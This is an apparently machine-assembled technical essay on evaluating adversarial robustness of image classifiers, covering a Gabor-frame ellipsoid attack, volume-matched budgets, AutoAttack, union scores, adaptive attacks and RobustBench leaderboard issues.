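A frequency mask deletes some waves and keeps the rest. Kouni and colleagues replaced the mask with a perturbation set in which some patterns can be larger than others but none is excluded. On ordinary ImageNet classifiers, their perturbations transferred to other models more than twice as often as those from AutoAttack. The two attacks searched sets of different shapes, so how to interpret this gap depends on what counts as an equal budget.

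### From localised waves to an ellipsoid

A DCT wave runs across a whole image, but a Gabor wave can describe a pattern in one part of the image because it is a wave multiplied by a window, a smooth bump that fades to zero on both sides. Sliding the window along a row of pixels and changing the wave's frequency produces a family of Gabor waves. The family is a frame if its members can be combined into any row. An overcomplete frame has more members than the row has pixels, so its waves overlap and different combinations of them can produce the same row.

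Let Ψ be the matrix that measures how strongly a perturbation δ matches each wave. Kouni and colleagues define the size of a perturbation by

size² = Σ dᵢ |(Ψδ)ᵢ|² = δᵀMδ,

where the dᵢ are weights and the matrix M combines them with the frame. Waves that overlap heavily with others get smaller weights, so that redundant waves do not dominate the total. The perturbation set contains every δ of size at most ε_G. It is an ellipsoid, a sphere stretched by different amounts along n perpendicular axes. The axes are short in directions where the frame responds strongly and long where it responds weakly.

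The attack runs 20 steps of PGD, with two changes to fit this shape:

- Each step follows M⁻¹g/√(gᵀM⁻¹g), where g is the gradient of the loss. This is the direction that increases the loss fastest for its size.
- If δ leaves the ellipsoid, the projection moves it to the nearest point inside. That point is (I + 2λM)⁻¹δ, where I is the identity matrix and a short numerical search finds the number λ.

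If M is the identity matrix, this is ordinary PGD with an ℓ2 budget.

The ellipsoid does not lower the dimension of the search. It allows perturbations in every direction, so the dimension ratio is 1, and the extra waves in the frame add no dimensions. But an ellipsoid with some very short axes is close to a subspace restriction, and it raises the same problem of comparison. If neither perturbation set contains the other, the nesting inequality does not apply, and a higher success rate in one does not prove that the search in the other missed an adversarial example.

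The published settings imply a very stretched shape. For ImageNet, the window is as wide as the image and moves one pixel at a time. Each wave has one of only two frequencies, so it either does not oscillate or changes sign at every pixel. This gives 448 waves for a row of 224 pixels.

If the window wraps around at the edge, as is usual, the weights dᵢ are all equal and the ellipsoid's axes are ordinary Fourier waves. The frame responds strongly only to the slowest and fastest waves. Along a single row, a middle-frequency wave can therefore be more than 500,000 times as large as a constant shift. The formulas thus describe an attack on the middle frequencies that almost rules out uniform changes in brightness. The set the code actually searched may be less extreme, because it was written in PyTorch, which normally calculates with about seven digits, too few to preserve such differences.

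### Transfer results

Kouni and colleagues computed perturbations on one model and tested them on others. Their robust models came from the collection introduced in *RobustBench* (2020). They compared the Gabor attack with AutoAttack and with Fourier PGD, which uses a frequency mask. AutoAttack and Fourier PGD had ℓ∞ budgets, and the Gabor attack's budgets were matched to these by volume. The table shows average success over all pairs of different models. In each cell, the first figure is for an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 on ImageNet or 8/255 on CIFAR-100, and the second is for twice that budget.

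| Attack | ImageNet, ordinary | ImageNet, robust | CIFAR-100, ordinary | CIFAR-100, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gabor | 74.5% / 75.4% | 63.4% / 63.5% | 96.5% / 96.9% | 85.1% / 83.8% |
| AutoAttack | 33.6% / 44.0% | 30.9% / 41.6% | 90.1% / 89.6% | 44.4% / 64.9% |
| Fourier PGD | 32.8% / 42.7% | 32.1% / 39.7% | 74.2% / 77.6% | 46.0% / 58.5% |

On the source model itself, the Gabor attack and AutoAttack had almost identical success rates, so the Gabor attack's advantage is in transfer to other models. For ordinary models, both attacks were close to the maximum success rate, so their similar rates are little help in comparing the strength of the two perturbation sets. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) similarly found that AutoAttack reduces nearly all models without adversarial training to below 10% accuracy.

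Some of the transfer successes may be errors that the target model makes anyway. Kouni and colleagues do not say whether they excluded images that the target misclassified before the attack. The four robust ImageNet models that Reznik and colleagues tested had error rates of 20% to 29% without an attack. If the models here were similar and their errors counted, those errors would make up most of AutoAttack's 30.9%. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) avoids this problem by testing only inputs that every compared system handles correctly.

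Doubling the budget on ImageNet raised the success rates of the other two attacks by 8 to 11 percentage points, but raised the Gabor attack's by less than one. This is unusual, because *BlackboxBench* (2023) found that success rises with the budget at a similar rate for most transfer attacks. Something other than the budget may have limited the Gabor perturbations, such as a small step size or clipping to valid pixel values. Or the perturbations may already have been large enough, with the remaining failures caused by their direction. Reporting the size of the finished perturbations would help decide between these explanations.

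Even with twice the budget, AutoAttack and Fourier PGD stayed below the Gabor attack's original results in every column, so a twofold mismatch in budget would not be enough to explain the Gabor attack's lead.

### What equal volume means

Kouni and colleagues set the Gabor budget so that the ellipsoid has the same volume as the ℓ∞ ball, the set of all perturbations within the ℓ∞ budget ε. This gives ε_G = ηε, with

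η = √(2n/(πe)) × (πn det M)^(1/(2n)),

where e is about 2.718 and det M is the determinant of M, which accounts for the stretching.

The simplest case is M = I, which makes the ellipsoid a sphere. For n = 150,528 and ε = 4/255, its radius is about 2.945. A corner of the ℓ∞ ball, where every pixel value changes by 4/255, has an ℓ2 length of 6.09 and lies far outside the sphere. But the sphere allows much larger changes to a few values. An attack can change 2,352 pixel values by about 15.5/255 each, nearly four times the ℓ∞ limit, if it leaves the rest unchanged. If it changes all of them equally, the limit is only 1.9/255.

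Either of these two sets can give the stronger attack, depending on the model. For a linear classifier with weights w, the best ℓ∞ perturbation changes the score by ε‖w‖₁, and the best perturbation in the sphere changes it by 2.945‖w‖₂. The table shows both changes for weights with ‖w‖₂ = 1.

| Weights | ℓ∞ ball | Sphere |
|---|---|---|
| Equal size on all 150,528 values | 6.09 | 2.945 |
| Bell curve over all values | 4.86 | 2.945 |
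| Equal size on 2,352 values, zero elsewhere | 0.76 | 2.945 |

With weights of equal size, the sphere becomes the stronger set once they cover fewer than about 23% of the values.

Stretching the sphere into an ellipsoid can change the result much more without changing the volume. If the ellipsoid allows perturbations ten times as long as the sphere's within the 2,352 low-frequency dimensions, its other axes need to be only 3.6% shorter to keep the volume constant. Experiments by Guo and colleagues suggested an alignment of about 0.63 between a ResNet-50's gradient and these frequencies. For a linear model with this alignment and normally distributed weights, the ellipsoid would allow a score change of about 18.7, nearly four times what the ℓ∞ ball of the same volume allows.

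Volume matching also does not work for subspaces with fewer than n dimensions. They have zero volume in the full space, so no finite budget within them could match the volume of the ℓ∞ ball.

### The case for matching volumes

Kouni and colleagues took the volume-matching rule from *Advocating for Multiple Defense Strategies against Adversarial Examples* (Araujo, Meunier and colleagues, 2020), which used it to compare ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks of "similar strength". For CIFAR-10, equal volume gave budgets of about 0.03 for ℓ∞ and 0.8 for ℓ2. Araujo and colleagues report that these are also the largest values that avoid visible changes.

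The rule depends only on the two sets, so researchers cannot adjust it to favour their attack on a particular model. It also sometimes agrees with common practice. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) tested ImageNet models with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 and an ℓ2 budget of 3, which is very close to the equal-volume radius. An ℓ∞-trained model had 27.6% robust accuracy under the ℓ∞ budget, and an ℓ2-trained model had 28.3% under the ℓ2 budget. Other published pairs are further from equal volume. Croce and Hein paired 8/255 with 0.5 on CIFAR-10, where the rule gives 0.84. *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (2023) paired 8/255 with 5 on ImageNet, where the rule gives 5.89.

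But the results of Araujo and colleagues also show that equal volume does not guarantee equal strength. They trained CIFAR-10 models against one norm and attacked them with both, using budgets of 0.031 and 0.83:

| Training | Accuracy under ℓ∞ PGD | Accuracy under ℓ2 PGD |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ adversarial training | 43% | 37% |
| ℓ2 adversarial training | 37% | 52% |

Each model was weaker against the norm it had not trained on. A model trained on ℓ∞ perturbations may therefore do worse against an ellipsoid than against an ℓ∞ ball of equal volume, even if Gabor waves play no special role.

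The same paper proves that ℓ2 and ℓ∞ balls of equal volume overlap less and less as the dimension grows, a result already stated in *Robust Neural Networks using Randomized Adversarial Training* (2019). In the dimension of an ImageNet image, the proof implies that the overlap is less than 10⁻⁶⁰⁰ of either ball's volume.

Volume describes where a random point is likely to fall, but adversarial perturbations are not random points. At a budget of 4/255, a random point in the ℓ∞ ball for ImageNet has an ℓ2 length of about 3.5. PGD moves towards the corners, where the length approaches 6.09. Araujo and colleagues also note that PGD perturbations occupy a very small part of the ball.

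### Other ways to match the budgets

Matching budgets by ℓ2 length would suit an attack defined by waves, because changing from pixels to perpendicular waves preserves this length. On CIFAR-10, Araujo and colleagues found average ℓ2 lengths of 1.40 to 1.64 for ℓ∞ PGD, compared with 0.83 for ℓ2 PGD, so matching lengths would give different budgets from matching volumes. It would also put ℓ∞ attacks at a disadvantage. For a linear model with normally distributed weights, an ℓ∞ perturbation changes the score only about 80% as much as the best perturbation of the same ℓ2 length.

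**Equal ℓ∞ size** would put both attacks within the limit used in ℓ∞ robustness claims, so every Gabor success would be a valid counterexample to a claim of robustness at 4/255. The Gabor perturbations would probably have to shrink considerably. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, ℓ2 PGD had an average largest pixel change of 0.075 on the ordinary model and 0.200 on the ℓ∞-trained one, about 2.4 and 6.5 times the matched ℓ∞ budget. The Gabor attack was not designed for this limit, so clipping its perturbations to fit might underestimate what Gabor waves can do. Applying the limit at every step of the attack would be fairer.

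Budgets can also be matched by **perceptual quality**, because perturbations of equal ℓ∞ size can differ greatly in visibility. Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization*, recommend running each attack at many budgets and plotting success against image quality. In their experiments at 16/255, plain PGD seemed less noticeable than stronger transfer attacks but succeeded only 32% of the time. The stronger attacks reached that success rate with smaller budgets, where their images scored better than PGD's.

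This method needs a measure of quality, and different measures give conflicting results. At 16/255, PGD's images scored better than those from OPS, a strong transfer attack, on LPIPS, which uses a neural network to compare an image with the original. They scored worse on NIQE, which estimates how natural an image looks without using the original. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that none of their measures fully matches human perception. *SCOOTER* (2025) collected human ratings of adversarial images and, for several attacks, found no clear relation between how noticeable an image was and how many models it fooled. Researchers therefore have to measure visibility separately from transfer.

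Kouni and colleagues used the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares local brightness, contrast and patterns and equals 1 for identical images. Their attack scored higher than the other two on the examples they show. By this measure, some successful Gabor perturbations preserve image structure well. The paper reports no averages, so the advantage may not hold over the whole test set. The ImageNet examples also use the budget matched to 8/255, not the 4/255 of the main transfer results.

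### AutoAttack as a transfer baseline

Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences. It has direct access to the model under attack and searches for any error on that model, whether or not the error transfers to other models. One of its four components, FAB, returns images on or very close to the decision boundary. Croce and Hein did not use FAB on randomised defences because even a small variation in the classifier could undo its perturbations. Switching to another model usually changes the classifier much more.

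Attackers who want perturbations to transfer between models usually search differently. Carlini and colleagues recommend perturbations that make the source model strongly prefer a wrong class, and ones that fool several source models at once. AutoAttack takes up to 100 steps per run, compared with 20 for the Gabor attack, but the longer search may not help transfer. In the experiments of Sharma and colleagues, extra steps on an adversarially trained source made full-space perturbations transfer less often. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) transferred perturbations between three CIFAR-10 defences, and its own combination of attacks beat AutoAttack in every case.

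Zhang, Luo and colleagues introduced Fourier PGD in *A Fourier Perspective of Feature Extraction and Adversarial Robustness* to study which frequencies networks rely on, and it was not designed for transfer either. Its ℓ∞ version leaks into other frequencies, as DCT-PGD does, so the comparison with the Gabor attack does not show how well a strictly confined frequency attack would transfer. Zhang and colleagues also offer a version that avoids the leak by omitting the sign and clipping steps.

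The choice of baseline can matter more than the gap Kouni and colleagues report. Dai and colleagues compared transfer attacks with a ResNet-50 as the source, all at 16/255. Their averages cover seven other models and the source itself:

| Attack | Average success |
|---|---|
| PGD | 32.0% |
| MI-FGSM, which adds momentum | 42.9% |
| DIM, which also varies the input image | 57.1% |
| GRA, which uses gradients at nearby images | 74.7% |
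| OPS | 96.1% |

The difference between PGD and OPS is 64 percentage points, and the difference between the Gabor attack and AutoAttack on ordinary ImageNet models is 41. The budgets differ by a factor of four, so these figures do not show that OPS would beat the Gabor attack. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) notes that improving transfer is much harder at 4/255 than at 16/255. The Gabor attack may be the strongest at the smaller budget, but showing this would require a comparison with dedicated transfer attacks.

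Two simpler baselines would test the explanation that Gabor waves match sensitivities shared between models. One is PGD in a sphere of equal volume, which has no frequency structure, and the other is the same attack in an ellipsoid with axes of the same lengths but random directions. If either transferred as well as the Gabor attack, the frame would not explain the attack's success.

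## How to compare restricted and unrestricted evaluations fairly

The Gabor attack's lead over AutoAttack is hard to interpret because the two attacks differed in perturbation set, budget and purpose. Researchers can avoid most such doubts by making a few decisions before running an attack and by recording the outcome for each image. The most important decision is whether the subspace defines what the attacker can do or only how the attack searches.

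### Real limits and search methods

A subspace is a real limit if the attacker cannot leave it. In an example from Godfrey and colleagues, the attacker controls only 50 of a model's 500 inputs. The right measure is then robust accuracy under changes to those 50 inputs. Full-space robust accuracy would be too pessimistic, because it also counts attacks that this attacker cannot carry out.

Restricting perturbations to low frequencies is usually just a search method, since anyone who can add a smooth pattern to an image file can also add fine grain. In that case, robust accuracy measured only in the low-frequency subspace overestimates robustness to an unrestricted attacker, as it did for Mądry's CIFAR-10 network.

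Carlini and colleagues ask that every evaluation begin with a threat model, which sets out the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities, and that attackers respect the threat model stated for the defence. An adversarial example outside that threat model may show that the defence has limited practical use, but only one within it refutes the claim made for the defence. A successful low-frequency perturbation within the claimed budget therefore counts as a refutation.

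Even when a restriction reflects a real limit on what the attacker can change, the evaluation still needs a strong search within that limit. If the attacker controls 50 inputs, those 50 dimensions replace the full space, and an attack that searches only some of them may still find errors that a search of all 50 misses.

### Making the two attacks comparable

The restricted and full-space attacks need the same norm and budget, and researchers should measure perturbation size on the finished images, after all masking and clipping. If some restricted perturbations exceed the full-space budget, researchers can count successes only from those within it. The full-space attack could also have found each of these successes. This filter works even when the two attacks' sets of allowed perturbations have different shapes, as when their budgets are matched by volume.

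It also helps to report the average size of the perturbations, both in the norm that sets the budget and in other norms. With an ℓ∞ budget, a low ℓ2 length may mean that the restriction weakened the attack by shortening the perturbation rather than by forcing it into worse directions. If the average size in the budget's own norm is well below the budget, the attack's steps may have been too short.

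The attacks also have to run on the same images, because comparing results from different samples can be misleading. In a tutorial for the *RobustBench* software, plain PGD leaves one network with 58% robust accuracy on 50 CIFAR-10 images, and two of AutoAttack's four components reduce that to 52%. The network's official score under the complete AutoAttack is 59.53%, but that was measured on the whole test set. Comparing that score with the 58% would make PGD look stronger than AutoAttack.

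Shortened evaluations cause a smaller error of this kind. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) used a quarter of the test images, 40 steps instead of 100 and no FAB attack, which gave accuracies about 0.5% above the public leaderboard. Its own comparisons are fair because it tested every model the same way, but comparing its results with leaderboard scores would not be fair. Evaluators should also state whether they count errors made before the attack as successes, and give the clean accuracy, because the counting rule changes the measured success rate too.

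Evaluators should also run the same attack in at least one other subspace of equal dimension, preferably a random one. This separates the effect of the chosen frequencies from the effect of having fewer dimensions, as with the four masks used by Sharma's team.

White-box and transfer results belong in separate columns because a transfer rate also depends on the source model. Transferred perturbations that fool the target model within the budget still count towards the target's union score.

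### Curves over budgets, steps and queries

Which of two attacks succeeds more often can depend on the perturbation budget, so a comparison at one budget may not hold at another. Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting success over a range of budgets wide enough for it to reach 100%. With no limit on the perturbation, an attack can replace the image with one from another class, so an attack that still fails on some images is faulty. Some robustness claims are impossible even at finite budgets. For example, the median ℓ2 distance from an MNIST digit to the nearest image with a different label is below 9, so no classifier can have a median robustness above that.

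When an attack is restricted to a subspace, its success rate may level off below 100% however large the perturbation budget. An attacker who can alter only 50 pixels, for example, cannot replace the whole image, so the subspace may contain no successful perturbation for some images. The success rate can also level off because the search misses perturbations that exist. To distinguish the two causes, researchers can enlarge the subspace in stages. The success rate at large budgets should rise along the way and reach 100% once the subspace is the full space, and if it doesn't, the search is at fault.

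Gradient steps and queries need different treatment. Carlini and colleagues point out that few realistic attackers could compute 100 gradient steps but not 1,000. White-box attacks should therefore run until their success stops rising, and researchers can check this by doubling the number of steps. With a perturbation limit of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, 100 to 1,000 steps are usually enough if each changes a pixel by up to one brightness level, although one attack needed a million. Comparing two white-box attacks before their success levels off measures how quickly they progress, as in the one-step tests on the 2017 defences.

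The number of queries matters because each one goes to a system that someone else controls and may limit or monitor. A fair comparison therefore needs the whole curve of success rate against number of queries. SimBA's low-frequency version did better than the unrestricted version on typical images and worse on the hardest ones, so results at a single query limit would not have shown both.

These tests come from a longer checklist that Carlini and colleagues published in 2019. Another item is to try at least 10,000 random perturbations per image, which should succeed less often than a white-box attack. Carlini and colleagues stress the checklist's main limitation, which is that an ineffective defence could pass every item, and some of the strongest defences, including Mądry's, do not satisfy all of them. They tell readers not to follow the checklist mindlessly.

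### The union score

Suppose a full-space attack breaks 400 of 1,000 images, and a low-frequency attack breaks 450, including 350 that the full-space attack also breaks. The union of the attacks counts an image as broken if either attack breaks it, so the total is 400 + 450 − 350 = 500. Robust accuracy is 60% under the full-space attack, 55% under the low-frequency attack and 50% under the union.

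If every low-frequency perturbation also satisfies the full-space budget, the full-space search missed solutions for the 100 images that only the restricted attack broke. The robust accuracy measured with the full-space attack is therefore at least ten percentage points too high. Comparing only the overall success rates would have established an error of just five points, because the full-space attack also broke 50 images that the restricted attack did not. The low-frequency search did not necessarily fail on those 50, since their solutions may all lie outside the subspace.

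A second model can reverse the ranking:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Broken by both attacks | 350 | 360 |
| Broken only by the full-space attack | 50 | 90 |
| Broken only by the low-frequency attack | 100 | 20 |
| Broken by neither | 500 | 530 |
| Robust accuracy, full-space attack | 60% | 55% |
| Robust accuracy, low-frequency attack | 55% | 62% |
| Robust accuracy, union | 50% | 53% |

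Model A looks more robust under the full-space attack, but model B is more robust when an image counts as broken if any of the attacks succeeds on it. Carlini and colleagues consider it useless to report that A is better against one attack and B against another, because a real attacker would use whichever works. They recommend taking the worst result across attacks for each image, then averaging over the images.

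The union score is still only an upper bound on robust accuracy, so a third attack could reverse the ranking again. Researchers also need to attack both models equally thoroughly, or the one they tested less will look better. With 1,000 images, a three-point difference between models may be due to chance.

Recording results image by image also makes the comparison between attacks more precise. For model A, the standard error of the five-point difference is about 1.2 points when both attacks use the same images, but it would be about 2.2 points with two separate samples of 1,000 images.

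### AutoAttack

AutoAttack is the most widely used union of attacks. Croce and Hein designed it to run without any manual tuning, because poorly chosen settings had made many defences look stronger than they were. It runs four attacks in turn, each on the images that the earlier ones failed to break:

1. APGD with cross-entropy, the usual training loss. The step size starts at 2ε. At set checkpoints, the attack halves it and returns to the best point so far if fewer than three quarters of recent steps raised the loss, or if the highest loss has stopped rising.
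2. APGD with a different loss, the difference of logits ratio (DLR), aimed at nine wrong classes in turn.
3. FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that causes an error, also for nine wrong classes.
4. Square, a query attack that makes random changes and keeps those that help, with 5,000 queries per image.

Multiplying all of a model's class scores by 1,000 leaves its answers the same, but its confidence rounds to 100% and the gradient of the cross-entropy loss becomes zero, which can make a gradient-based attack fail. The DLR loss avoids this problem by dividing the gap between the correct class's score and the best wrong one by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores, so multiplying the scores doesn't change the loss. On one CIFAR-10 network with very large scores, robust accuracy was 79.67% under the attack using cross-entropy and 41.16% under the attack using DLR.

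The table shows robust accuracy for three other CIFAR-10 networks that Croce and Hein tested. In the k-Winners-Take-All (k-WTA) network, each layer keeps only its largest values and sets the rest to zero, which is designed to make gradients useless. The other two networks are by Zhang and Xu and by Carmon and colleagues. The budget was 0.031 for k-WTA and 8/255 (about 0.0314) for the others.

| | k-WTA | Zhang and Xu | Carmon and colleagues |
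|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 79.28% | 90.25% | 89.69% |
| APGD, cross-entropy | 39.99% | 71.40% | 61.74% |
| APGD, DLR | 32.34% | 37.54% | 59.54% |
| FAB | 79.28% | 38.99% | 60.12% |
| Square | 20.44% | 66.88% | 66.63% |
| AutoAttack (union) | 18.50% | 36.45% | 59.53% |
| Original paper's figure | 52.4% | 68.7% | 62.5% |

With the first attack alone, Zhang and Xu's network would rank almost ten points above Carmon's, but it ranks 23 points below when an image counts as broken if any of the attacks breaks it. On k-WTA, FAB broke no images, while Square, which needs no gradients, broke most of them.

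AutoAttack gave lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one of 49 models, and for 13 of them the difference exceeded ten percentage points. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, overstates this as a drop of more than ten points for over 50 models.

Smaller reversals also occur among newer ImageNet models. On the same 1,000 images, Reznik and colleagues measured accuracies of 48.4% for a Wide ResNet and 46.0% for a small XCiT transformer under 100 steps of PGD, and 42.4% and 43.1% under AutoAttack. The AutoAttack gap is only seven images, so the two models are best treated as equal.

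None of AutoAttack's four component attacks specifically searches low frequencies, so an attack restricted to them could succeed on images where all four fail. No published study seems to report how many such images there are for current robust models.

*Beyond Accuracy* also mentions the criticisms that AutoAttack's perturbations are easy to detect and that its results depend on image resolution. Detectability does not affect a claim about every perturbation within a budget, but it matters if the system screens its inputs. The dependence on resolution is a reason to compare models only at the same image size.

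### Adapting the attack to the defence

Taking the union of several attacks does not help if they all fail for the same reason. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) re-examined 13 defences from leading conferences. Almost all had already been tested with adaptive attacks, which are designed for a specific defence. The new attacks got around all 13 and reduced accuracy well below what the original papers had claimed. A common mistake in the original evaluations was to reuse an attack that had broken an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one.

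Their attacks were simpler than those in the original evaluations. They read each paper and its code for possible weaknesses, wrote a loss function to exploit them, chose a method of optimising it, and repeated the process with what they had learned. Most of the effort went into the loss function. If it is badly chosen, even maximising it perfectly may not produce an error. A restricted attack and a full-space attack that share such a loss can give very similar results that are both wrong.

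An attack adapted to a defence that filters frequencies computes its gradients through the filter and also searches the frequencies that the filter lets through. Before trusting such a new attack, researchers should run it on a model known to be vulnerable, as Carlini and colleagues advise. If the attack fails on that model, its failure against a defence is not evidence that the defence works.

Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, since no single strategy would have worked on all 13 defences. That conclusion was about fixed procedures, and a language model that reads a defence's code and writes an attack for it is not one. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) tests this ability by requiring the model to produce 1,000 perturbed images within a stated bound for each defence. It recommends reporting the result for every defence separately, which shows whether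 a model breaks a few defences completely or weakens many slightly.

*Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) describes robustness evaluations as particularly sensitive to an attack's settings and implementation, and *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) warns against relying on off-the-shelf attack implementations without validating them.

### RobustBench in 2026

The RobustBench leaderboard scores models with AutoAttack at fixed budgets. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still calls it the reference benchmark. By July 2026, the leaderboard listed 186 adversarially trained models in the four categories that Bunzel counted, but its newest CIFAR-10 entries were from 2024.

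To keep its standard test meaningful, the leaderboard excludes models whose gradients are generally zero, models with random components, and models that run an optimisation for each input. The first rule excludes JPEG compression, and the second excludes random resizing. Many of the defences that restricted attacks revealed the most about were therefore ineligible.

The software also prints a warning if Square lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2% compared with the gradient-based attacks. The k-WTA network prompted this rule. When *RobustBench* ran Square from 30 random starts instead of one, the network's robust accuracy fell from 18.50% to 7.40%, so even the estimate from all four attacks combined had been more than 11 points too high.

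RobustBench treats AutoAttack and adaptive attacks as complementary and reports the best known robust accuracy, which is the lowest that any valid attack has achieved. Using this figure instead of AutoAttack accuracy affects the current CIFAR-100 ranking. The leading model, by Wang and colleagues, has 42.67% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. Adding MeanSparse, a defence that removes small variations in a network's internal values, to the same network seemed to raise this to 44.78%. But RobustBench lists a best known accuracy of 42.25% for the combination, from APGD with BPDA, compared with 42.66% for the original network. The apparent gain of about two points was an evaluation artefact, probably caused by masked gradients.

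Bunzel's critique of the leaderboard repeats the mistake when it ranks models by AutoAttack score. It therefore names a MeanSparse network as the most robust on CIFAR-10, with 75.28%. The leaderboard's best known figure for that network is 73.10%, which puts it second to a model with 73.71%.

Bunzel's main criticism, that robustness papers rarely report how much a defence reduces clean accuracy, is well founded. The robust models had clean accuracy 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points lower on average, depending on the category, than ordinary models of the same or a similar architecture. *FastAT Benchmark* (2026) adds that entries differ in architecture, training budget and use of synthetic images, so a higher rank does not show that a training method is better.

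### Several kinds of perturbation

A union of attacks can combine several searches of one perturbation set or searches of different sets. Adding a low-frequency attack within the same ℓ∞ budget gives a better estimate of robustness within that budget. Adding rotations or colour changes measures robustness to a more capable attacker, so the new errors do not show that the ℓ∞ attack missed adversarial examples within its budget.

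Model rankings can change a great deal between kinds of perturbation. The RobustBench tutorial tests four CIFAR-10 models on 1,000 images with the heaviest level of artificial fog, which is not optimised against the models. The table compares those results with the leaderboard's figures for ℓ∞ attacks at 8/255.

| Model | Robust accuracy, ℓ∞ | Accuracy in fog |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0% | 74.4% |
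| Engstrom and colleagues | 49.25% | 38.8% |
| Rice and colleagues | 53.42% | 22.0% |
| Carmon and colleagues | 59.53% | 31.1% |

A defence that claims robustness only to ℓ∞ perturbations does not have to withstand other image changes, such as fog. For defences that claim general robustness, Carlini and colleagues recommend also testing with rotations, shifts, common image corruptions and random noise. They warn against training on these tests, because that would defeat the tests' purpose.

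The largest comparison in *Auto-ART*'s survey tested 16 models against 180 attacks from nine families. In the worst case, the models did worse than random guessing. A worst-case score depends heavily on the strongest attack, so it is hard to interpret without the results for each attack type and strength. A model can score very badly because of one very large colour change, even if it resists every other attack.

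### Patterns and the tests that explain them

The table lists common results, their most likely causes and a test that would help decide. A result can have more than one cause.

| Observed pattern | Likely cause | Deciding test |
|---|---|---|
| The restricted attack breaks images that the full-space attack does not, within the same budget | The full-space search missed solutions | Start the full-space attack from the restricted solutions, then try more steps, restarts and another loss |
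| The restricted attack does better, but some finished perturbations exceed the full-space budget | Unequal budgets | Apply the limit at every step and count only images within it |
| The restricted curve levels off below 100% | The subspace contains no solution for some images, or the search is stuck | Enlarge the subspace in stages and add restarts |
| Every subspace of equal dimension helps about equally | Fewer dimensions, or a step size that suits smaller spaces | Retune the step size separately for each dimension |
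| Only low frequencies help, and only with a preprocessor in place | The preprocessor removes fine detail | Run the full-space attack through the preprocessor |
| Success falls as the budget grows | A faulty optimiser or poor step size | Reuse solutions from smaller budgets and retune the steps |
| A query or transfer attack beats the white-box attack | Gradient masking | Use BPDA, another loss or more random starts |
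| The restriction helps in transfer but not on the source model | Full-space perturbations rely on details of the source | Change the source and compare with dedicated transfer attacks |
| A model resists only the attack used in training | It learned the traces of that attack | Run a different attack on the final model's own gradients |
| Two models change places when the attack changes | At least one score is incomplete | Compare unions on the same images, with an adapted attack for each model |
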